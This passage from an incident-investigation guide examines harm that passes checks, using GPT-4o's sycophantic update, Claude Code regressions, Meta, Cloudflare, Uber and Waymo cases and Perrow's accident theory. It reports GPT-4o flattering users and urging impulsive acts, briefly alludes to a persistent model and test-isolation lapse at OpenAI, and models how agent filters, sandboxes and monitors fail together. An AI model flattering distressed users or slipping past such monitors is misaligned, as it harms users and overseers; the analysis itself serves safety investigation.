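The reply is weaker on definitions. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) reports the criticism that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once someone defines the boundaries of success. Haavik does not take sides on that, but notes that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label Safety-I, so the debate has really had only one party. *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2022) adds that the literature on all the rival approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree.

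Leveson's argument about definitions is more convincing. An investigator needs to say which harm the controls had to prevent, and "things going right" doesn't specify one. But the dispute does little to weaken the case for comparing planned and actual work, because Leveson also values investigations for exposing false assumptions about how a system operates.

The two approaches would have led to similar checks at OpenAI in June. Someone following Hollnagel would have looked at how ordinary test runs reached their scores, and someone following Leveson would have checked whether the assumptions behind the isolation still held in operation. Either check could have revealed the message board weeks before the attack. The approaches would differ more over what to do next. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent because persistence helps with hard tasks, and the same trait kept it working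 on impossible ones. Someone following Hollnagel would consider what OpenAI would lose by training that persistence away, whereas someone following Leveson would want OpenAI to first define the limits within which a persistent model is safe.

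## Examining the release checks that an AI system passed

Before a company releases or updates an AI system, it usually runs checks such as ability tests, safety evaluations and a trial with a few users. If the system then causes harm, the team can often truthfully say that the system passed every check. In a *compliance-driven failure*, a team treats a passed check as proof of safety even though the check did not measure the harm that followed. Unlike a team that gradually accepts a known problem, this team may not know that a problem exists.

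Investigators can ask four questions about any check that a system passed:

1. What did it measure, and was that the harm that occurred?
2. Whom did it cover? This includes the users, the version of the system and the length of use.
3. Where did its threshold come from? Someone chose the pass mark, or the standard behind it, for a reason.
4. Which path was exempt from it? Some changes or accounts may avoid the check with full approval.

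The fourth question is usually the hardest to answer from documents, because a test plan rarely lists what skips the test. It can help to ask engineers how they would make an urgent change in the middle of the night.

A study of workplace incidents suggests that AI systems often do harm by working in a way their users did not want. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI systems in 214 incidents with what workers in those jobs said they preferred, such as a precise tool rather than a basic one. It attributed about 83% of the incidents to a mismatch between the two. A tool can have such a mismatch and still pass every test its developers wrote. But the study used a language model to judge from news reports whether each mismatch had caused the incident, and the 83% figure doesn't show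 which checks the tools had passed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch.

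| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run on fixed sets of questions | Skills such as maths and coding, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI reports no problem |
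| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI's researchers were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

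The fault may even have improved the A/B test results, since people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train this update, and the A/B test measured the same kind of ratings. So OpenAI was partly testing whether the model did what it had just been trained to do. A good result was therefore likely, and it provided little evidence about anything else.

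The test also relied on aggregate figures from a small group. OpenAI later recognised that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. If flattery mainly harms people in distress, the average rating could rise even as those people became worse off.

OpenAI mentions no threshold for holding back an update when the numbers looked good but the expert testers were uneasy. It had to decide whether to hold this update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the trial users had reacted well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

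The A/B test gave OpenAI little reason to overrule the testers, whose job was to catch what the other checks missed. Users can enjoy a model that is also slightly off, so the test result didn't really conflict with the testers' concerns. In OpenAI's defence, the complaint was vague, and a company can't release much if it stops whenever a tester is uneasy. Some testers were worried about tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy.

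A whole class of problems was exempt in the sense that it could not formally stop a launch. The safety evaluations that could stop one mostly covered misuse, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. OpenAI does not report that anyone skipped a required step. But the model contradicted a passage of the Model Spec written before the event, so this was a mixed case even if everyone followed the release process.

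OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday live use had made it clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had gotten worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems they reported varied widely. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these problems to three separate changes. The harm was milder than in the GPT-4o case, but each change had passed its checks for a different reason.

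On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster for most tasks. The tests seem to have been accurate, but Anthropic had misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. An investigator would learn little by rerunning those tests and more by asking who decided that the loss of quality was acceptable. Taken alone, this change is close to a pure case of harm with every rule followed, since Anthropic approved a trade-off and got roughly the results it had measured.

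The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The code had passed several human and automated reviews, several types of tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. These checks missed the bug because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of the tool rather than the version it uses to test new features.

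On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, including a 100-word limit on most final responses. Its evaluations had shown no decline over several weeks of testing. During the investigation Anthropic ran a broader set, removing lines of the instructions to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A small drop on one test out of many could be chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. But the drop appeared in both of the models it names, so the original evaluations had probably measured too little.

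The bug makes the episode a mixed case. It also made the other two changes harder to find, because each change affected different users at different times and the complaints at first looked like normal variation.

### When the standard itself permits the harm

A check can measure the right thing but compare it with a bad standard. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that told staff and contractors which chatbot responses to treat as acceptable. The document allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages allowing these conversations were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

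A reviewer who passed such a conversation would have been following that document. If Meta is right that the passages contradicted its other policies, then its written requirements conflicted, and an investigator would need to find out which ones the reviewers used. It would also be worth asking each approver what they were approving. Lawyers may have checked the document for legal risk and engineers may have checked whether they could apply it, each assuming that someone else had judged whether the examples were acceptable.

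The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children. To find that out, an investigator would need the chat logs and evidence of how reviewers applied the standard.

### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta normally removes a Facebook or Instagram post, or covers it with a warning, once a reviewer or an automated system finds that it breaks the rules. Under an exception called cross-check, posts from listed accounts, including those of politicians, celebrities and business partners, stay fully visible while further reviewers look at them.

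The programme has a reasonable purpose. In December 2022 the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* noted that Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Some of those mistakes silence journalists or people who repost abuse to condemn it. But the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds, concluded that the programme mainly served Meta's business interests. Meta chose which accounts to list partly by how senior an executive would have to get involved if it removed something by mistake.

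Decisions took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One took 222 days. Meta told the Board that most views come soon after a post is published, so a post that broke the rules could reach most of its audience before anyone took it down.

In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. Fortune (2022) reports that people viewed them 56 million times and that they stayed online for more than a day. Meta blamed a backlog of reviews. It eventually removed the images but left Neymar's account active, although the normal penalty was to disable it. The programme called for leaving the images up during the review, but Meta says it never intended to have a constant backlog. The Neymar case is therefore only partly an example of harm caused by following the rules. A clear example would be a harmful post that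 stayed up for days while reviewers worked through it as planned.

Meta judged cross-check by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that later reviewers cleared. For listed accounts, this ranged from 30% to 90% over a year. A high rate means that later reviewers often disagreed with the first decision, but they may have been wrong. The Oversight Board saw no evidence that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Coverage was also uneven, as the United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists.

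Meta had a second kind of exemption, which it calls "technical corrections". These automatically block enforcement of a particular rule against a particular account, with no review. Meta admitted that different teams had sometimes applied different corrections to the same account, unintentionally exempting it from a wide range of rules.

Staff had raised the problem years earlier. A confidential internal review from 2019 found the favouritism widespread and "not publicly defensible", according to reporting quoted in Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*.

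In its reply to the Oversight Board, Meta agreed to clear the programme's backlog and publish how many accounts benefit from technical corrections. It said that it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review, and would look for other ways to limit harm while content awaited that review. It refused to label protected accounts publicly, because labels could attract attackers and encourage abuse of the system. It audits most listed accounts yearly, but kept a three-year cycle for a small group that includes former officials. The Board later reported that Meta had cleared the outstanding backlogs and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half.

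The ordinary rules have changed too. In 2025 Meta said it would stop proactively scanning for "less severe policy violations", according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). In March of that year the cross-check teams asked the Board how to extend the programme to more users, according to Turner's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025). Protected and ordinary accounts may now be treated more alike, partly because Meta proactively looks for fewer violations on ordinary accounts. An investigator of a cross-check case therefore needs both the ordinary rules and the exception as they stood on the day of the post.

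### Cloudflare's fast path

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites and filters out attacks. Its main check on new software is a gradual release, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, with an automatic system that reverses a release if it causes trouble. Changing settings quickly is useful against attackers, but according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), these changes skipped the gradual release and reached most of the network within seconds.

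One such change spread on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a bot. Every few minutes, it rebuilds a file listing the traits the model considers and sends it to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions caused the file to fill with duplicate entries. The software that read the file allowed at most 200 traits and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, the code did not handle the error, and the software crashed. Core traffic was largely back to normal about three hours after the first errors.

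On 5 December, Cloudflare began gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. Staff then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers, so they switched it off using the fast path. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they followed the standard procedure. An old fault in code written in the Lua programming language then caused about 25 minutes of errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

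Both are mixed cases. In November the software lacked a way to handle an oversized file, and the query that built the file did not specify which database to read. In December the Lua code tried to use an object that did not exist once the test rules were off. The fault had gone undetected for many years because nobody had ever used the off switch on that type of rule.

In both outages, Cloudflare was rolling out the first change gradually. It was updating the database permissions step by step in one and deploying the larger buffer in stages in the other. The damage came from something that followed each change and went out by the fast path. An investigator who examined only the first change would have found a careful rollout.

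The gradual database update made the November outage harder to diagnose. At first only some database machines produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. This pattern made engineers suspect an attack.

### Whether another check would help

Organizations usually respond to an incident by adding a check. In a survey described in ACM Queue, 91% of respondents considered collecting and recording fixes to be the core purpose of post-incident reviews. The same article follows 12 engineers for three months at a company whose reviews concentrated instead on what each team had believed about the system and where those beliefs differed. Teams there could decide not to make a fix. A study of one company, chosen because it already performed well, can't show that this approach prevents more incidents, but it does show that reviews can produce useful results other than a list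 of new checks.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Those tests should help catch the same problem again, but not problems that nobody has thought to measure. The company also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and even if A/B tests look good. This is probably the more important change, because OpenAI went ahead with the April 2025 launch even though testers had noticed something.

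Adding checks helps less when they all tend to miss the same problems. The Claude Code bug got past reviews, tests and staff use, and another test of the same kind would probably have missed it too. Anthropic took a better approach and reran its automated code review on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, a reviewer based on Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while one based on the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more code. The rerun is stronger evidence than most new checks have, although one known bug doesn't show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms.

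More reviewers using the same document would not have changed Meta's chatbot standards, because they would have approved the same conversations, only more consistently.

Cross-check was itself an extra check, and it caused harm. A listed account's post could go through five reviews, counting the first, and it stayed up permanently if any later reviewer found no violation. Suppose each reviewer makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of the others. With one review, 10% of harmful posts stay up. If a post has to fail four reviews before Meta removes it, about 34% of harmful posts stay up (1 − 0.9⁴), while wrongful removals fall from 10% to 0.01% (0.1⁴). These error rates are invented, and real reviewers tend to make some of the same mistakes, but the trade-off generally runs in this direction. Whoever proposes an extra review should say which kind of error it reduces and what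 happens while the review is pending.

Cloudflare already had the right check and needed to apply it to more changes. By spring 2026, it had built a tool that releases settings gradually and reverses them automatically. If its systems can't read a new file, they also keep using the last working one where possible. The company believes this work would have prevented both outages, which is plausible because the tool deals with the path they had in common. But Cloudflare says only that settings no longer spread instantly "in most cases", so anyone investigating a future outage should find out which cases remain.

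Some urgent changes may need to stay fast, and a safeguard can itself cause damage. After the November outage, Cloudflare's list of remedies included more global "kill switches" for turning features off quickly. The December outage began when staff used a kill switch that had worked several times before. The switch correctly skipped the test rules, but an error occurred in the code that ran next.

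## Finding harmful interactions between parts that each worked

Investigators who test parts one at a time can easily miss a harmful connection between them, such as the one between Cloudflare's kill switch and the code that ran after it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of accidents that arise from such connections and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

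### Perrow's theory

Perrow assumes that anything can fail, including designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment. In a *component failure accident*, a part fails and the damage follows in a way people can understand, as when a dam gives way. In a *system accident*, two or more failures, often small ones, interact in a way nobody anticipated.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes Three Mile Island as four failures that the operators could easily have handled one at a time. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings. The operators made things worse by following their training, and over half of the reactor core melted.

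According to Perrow, two properties make a system prone to accidents like this. One is *complex* interactions, in which parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that are hard to see. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault in one stage can show up somewhere unexpected. In *linear* interactions, parts affect each other in an expected order, as on an assembly line. Perrow's signs of complexity include feedback loops, indirect information and *common-mode connections*, where several parts depend on the same thing.

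The other property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, one event forces the next so quickly that people have little time or slack to intervene. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order of steps or find a substitute.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

Perrow argues that system accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and he calls them "normal" because they are inevitable. A nuclear plant is tightly coupled because its processes often can't be delayed. A university also has many unexpected interactions, but it is more loosely coupled, so there is time to replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

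Extra safeguards don't necessarily help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and the core partially melted. Backups can also share a weakness. On one flight out of Miami, a Lockheed L-1011 lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off every engine's oil plugs.

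Perrow's system accidents still involve failures, but harm can also occur when no part fails. Dulac and colleagues give the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted these as a sign of landing, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both performed correctly, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

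Writers on AI sometimes blur the distinction between accidents caused by interacting failures and accidents in which every part worked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites Perrow for disasters in which components "appear to operate as intended", but attributes those disasters to interacting minor failures. An investigator who has found no failures can use Perrow's questions about interactions, but shouldn't cite his theory as proof that such accidents are inevitable.

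Calling a system complex and tightly coupled also isn't enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Mapping what the parts share is one way to produce that account.

### Mapping what the parts share

1. List the parts, people and safeguards, and every exception in force on the day, including those nobody has connected with the harm.
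2. For each entry, write down the resources it uses, the assumptions it depends on and the safeguard that is supposed to catch its mistakes.
3. Mark everything that appears under more than one entry.
4. For each shared item, work out what would happen to all its users at once if the resource ran short, the assumption were false or the safeguard missed something. Estimate how long anyone would have to intervene.
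5. Check the result against the records, and look for days when the same overlap existed and no harm followed.

A shared resource could be a network connection, a radio frequency or on-call staff time. Shared assumptions, like the one behind both guidance units on Ariane 5, are harder to find because people often don't write them down. A shared safeguard is often a person, since it is easy to write "an operator will step in" in many different approvals.

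The last step is the same kind of comparison that OpenAI's harmless test runs allowed. Perrow complains that investigators rarely make it. They blame conditions A and B without visiting the plants that had both conditions but no accident, so they may miss a condition C that explains why the accident happened.

### The arithmetic of combined exceptions

An approver considering one exception usually assumes the other safeguards are in place. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this assumption can be.

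Suppose a company tests AI agents behind three independent safeguards. A filter misses 1 in 10 dangerous events, a sandbox misses 1 in 100 and a human monitor misses 1 in 10. An event does harm only if all three miss it, which happens for 1 in 10,000 dangerous events (1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10). Three teams then each ask for an exception that removes one safeguard.

| Safeguards removed | Share that gets through | Expected number in 100 dangerous events | Chance that at least one gets through |
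|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Filter | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Sandbox | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Monitor | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Filter and monitor | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Filter and sandbox | 1 in 10 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Sandbox and monitor | 1 in 10 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| All three | All | 100 | 100% |

The last column comes from 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, where *p* is the share that gets through.

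Suppose the company approves the first two exceptions separately. One approver sees a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other sees 1 in 100. Each figure is correct if only that exception is in force. But the first exception multiplies the risk by 10 and the second by 100, so together they multiply it by 1,000. The result is 10 harmful events in 100, rather than the roughly 1.1 that adding the two figures would give. If the company also approves the third exception, it has no protection left, even though no approver saw a figure worse than 1 in 100.

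The example also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but real safeguards often don't. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply the assumed failure probabilities of individual components, get a very low number and ignore the risk.

Imagine that the filter and the monitor both rely on the same log, so the monitor misses exactly the events that the filter misses. With all three safeguards in place, 1 in 1,000 events gets through, ten times the calculated rate. Removing only the filter doesn't change that rate, because the monitor still catches everything the filter would have caught. One team's test would therefore correctly show that the filter was unnecessary, and another team could get the same result for the monitor. If each team then removes the safeguard it tested, the rate rises to 1 in 100.

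A single outside event can also disable all three safeguards at once. If a network outage does this during 1 in 1,000 dangerous events, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 1,000. Even an otherwise perfect filter would barely reduce that rate, because the outage would disable the filter too.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of exceptions. A test like AISI's, with open internet access and switched-off classifiers, has only one pair of exceptions to review. But 12 exceptions make 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2) and 220 groups of three. The Space Shuttle's 3,000 waivers made about 4.5 million pairs, which nobody could have reviewed one by one.

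The map of shared items reduces the number of pairs to check. If the 12 exceptions fall into four groups of three, and each group weakens protection against a different harm, only 12 of the 66 pairs need a close look. But the grouping could be wrong, because the map leaves out any connection that nobody thought of, and those connections worried Perrow most.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

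The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path correctly.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, and did not alert the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its programmed braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The car sounded an alert, started to plan a gradual slowdown, and hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

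The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo made this exception because the two systems conflicted. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

| Decision | Protection it removed | What remained |
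|---|---|---|
| Switch off Volvo's systems in self-driving mode | Early warning and automatic braking | The operator |
| Delay emergency braking by one second, with no alert | An immediate reaction by Uber's software | The operator |
| Don't brake hard when a crash is unavoidable | A slower impact | The operator |
| Use one operator instead of two | A second person watching | The other operator |

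Uber cut the number of operators in October 2017, about five months before the crash, according to *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022). Someone reviewing any one of these decisions could reasonably have thought that an attentive person would cover the gap, but the last column of the table shows that all four depended on the same person.

The operator was looking down until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records show that the phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been looking at the tablet that displayed information from Uber's software.

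The disabled warning might also have helped the operator do her job. Volvo later ran a simulation in which its system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, while the operator was still looking down. Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The exception therefore removed one safeguard and made the operator, who was meant to compensate for it, less reliable.

In the same simulation, Volvo's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo ran the simulation on its own product and assumed ideal sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian system was meant to work. But Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed time to walk only another 2.1 feet (64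 cm) to cross safely.

Tempe was a mixed case, because Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road and she didn't. The NTSB named this failure as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

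Uber should have expected the operator to be distracted. The NTSB calls long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber could have checked recordings of its operators but rarely did. If the investigation had stopped at the operator's phone use, the other three protections would still have been switched off or limited the next time an operator was distracted. Since the crash, Uber has made Volvo's systems available while its own software is driving, so the incompatibility could evidently be solved.

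By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The same overlap of decisions must have existed on many harmless trips, though not on those with a second operator. This suggests that the overlap made the crash possible, but that the crash also required an unusual pedestrian and a distracted operator at the same moment.

### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

A precaution can also cause trouble if many machines rely on the same people to carry it out. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped, some of them in the middle of intersections, according to Fortune (2025). Local News Matters reports that over 1,500 cars were disabled.

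Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request remote confirmation before they proceed. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. The Voice SF reported that Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors the cars had coped at first, but the checks overloaded the system as the evening went on.

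Trouble can start suddenly when cars send requests faster than remote staff can answer them. In an invented example, staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars send 30, nobody waits long. If demand doubles to 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and blocking the street, and the last one won't get an answer for 15 minutes.

Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is hard to do if the company treats each car as independent.

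The surge also affected people who needed the cars moved. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says Waymo told a hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). San Francisco's filing listed three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response, but the city said its records couldn't give a complete picture.

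The failures in Tempe and San Francisco had nearly opposite causes. Uber had removed protections until one operator had to make up for all of them, while Waymo had added a protection that relied on the same remote staff for its whole fleet. San Francisco involved no approved exception, but much like the exemption on Ariane 5, the rule depended on an unwritten condition, which was that only a few cars would send requests for help at once.

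San Francisco also looks closer to a pure case. The power grid failed, but Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, and by its account they asked for confirmation as intended. An investigator would still want to know how quickly Waymo was required to answer its hotline and how many staff its plans called for. If Waymo had promised to answer first responders within a few minutes, the case would be mixed.

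Waymo can now notify all its cars of a regional outage. The cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, Jain said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling between the cars, and it seems better than only hiring more staff, who could be overwhelmed by a larger outage. But the fix is an exception to the confirmation rule, and it applies when the streets are most unusual, so someone should record what replaces the human check.

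It also addresses only one cause of a surge. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the city's mayor asked for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies after further gridlock involving Waymo cars during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations.

### Vague categories and untestable predictions

Perrow's theory has had critics for decades. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that it applies to very few accidents, defines its concepts badly, is wrong in some crucial respects and offers little help with policy. In the later *Issues in safety science*, Hopkins says the theory "fails to explain any real accident".

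Any list of normal accidents would have to include Three Mile Island, but Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, questions whether even that accident fits. Perrow's own account gives some reason for doubt, because if three of the four failures had happened before, the plant's owners and regulators had some warning, even if nobody could have predicted the exact combination.

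Perrow agrees that the category is small. He excludes Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. By that standard, the Tempe crash probably wasn't a system accident either, since Uber could have foreseen a distracted operator. Kroll and colleagues similarly say that closer study of disasters usually shows that people knew about the hazards and did not act, so they call it a misconception that disasters result from unforeseeable interactions.

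Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, uses the 1988 fuselage failure of an Aloha Airlines jet to challenge the idea that every failure implies an error and is in principle foreseeable. This is a useful caution against hindsight. Even so, investigators should conclude that nobody could have known only if the approval file and the warnings people received support it, not just because the system was complex.

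The complaint about definitions is largely justified. Perrow places dams and universities on a chart by judgement, with no units for complexity or coupling, so two investigators could easily put the same AI system in different places. But the individual traits are more precise than the overall categories. Investigators can check whether two radars use the same frequency without deciding whether the car as a whole is "complex".

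Another criticism, made in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, is that no record of past safety, however long, rules out a future normal accident. An accident at a plant seems to support the theory, but the absence of one doesn't count against it, because the accident may not have happened yet.

Defenders can test narrower claims. Perrow describes how the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system, compared normal accident theory with its main rival, and found the rival weaker. Near misses help because they are more common than disasters. For approved exceptions, a company could check whether tests with several overlapping exceptions have more near misses than tests with one. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that riskier tests get more exceptions.

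### Whether system accidents are preventable

Leveson, Dulac and Marais credit Perrow with identifying complexity and coupling as critical factors but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy and so concludes that every safety measure adds complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, use a safer material, simplify a design or separate parts that don't need to interact. They don't have to predict every accident either, since a ship needs lifeboats whatever causes it to sink.

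This criticism is stronger as a point about engineering than as a description of Perrow, who recommends some of the same measures. Perrow wants society to abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, but proposes scaling back others or redesigning them with more linear interactions and looser coupling. He also says that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become less so. His example is air traffic control, where separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling.

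High-reliability researchers also object to Perrow's fatalism. They study organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Perrow thinks that tight coupling requires central control and complex interactions require local control, and that an organisation can hardly have both. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that these researchers think it can have both. Local staff make decisions quickly, while shared goals, training and culture keep those decisions consistent.

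Dulac and colleagues are unconvinced by the examples. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights in bad weather. These systems are loosely coupled and well understood, so their safety tends to support Perrow's argument. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may abort a landing, but this local authority only covers decisions that add caution. Hopkins adds that researchers have been unable to identify high-reliability organisations on which to test the theory.

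Williams and Yampolskiy also describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation may begin with good procedures and well-trained people, as high-reliability researchers describe. Its everyday practice then slowly drifts from the written procedures, usually without harm, because there is enough slack to absorb mistakes. If an emergency suddenly requires everyone to coordinate closely, people are no longer prepared, and a normal accident can follow. Shrivastava and colleagues also note that the inevitability of an accident matters little in practice if the expected wait for one is longer than the system will be in use.

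Waymo's experience partly fits this account, though its staff don't appear to have drifted from the confirmation rule. The fleet grew while the rule stayed the same, and nobody noticed the mismatch until the cars all needed help on the same evening. An investigator should therefore put a date on the map of shared items and redraw it for earlier stages of the system, because two exceptions that were safe together at a small scale may not be safe at a larger one.

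## Tracing why the organisation's controls allowed the harm

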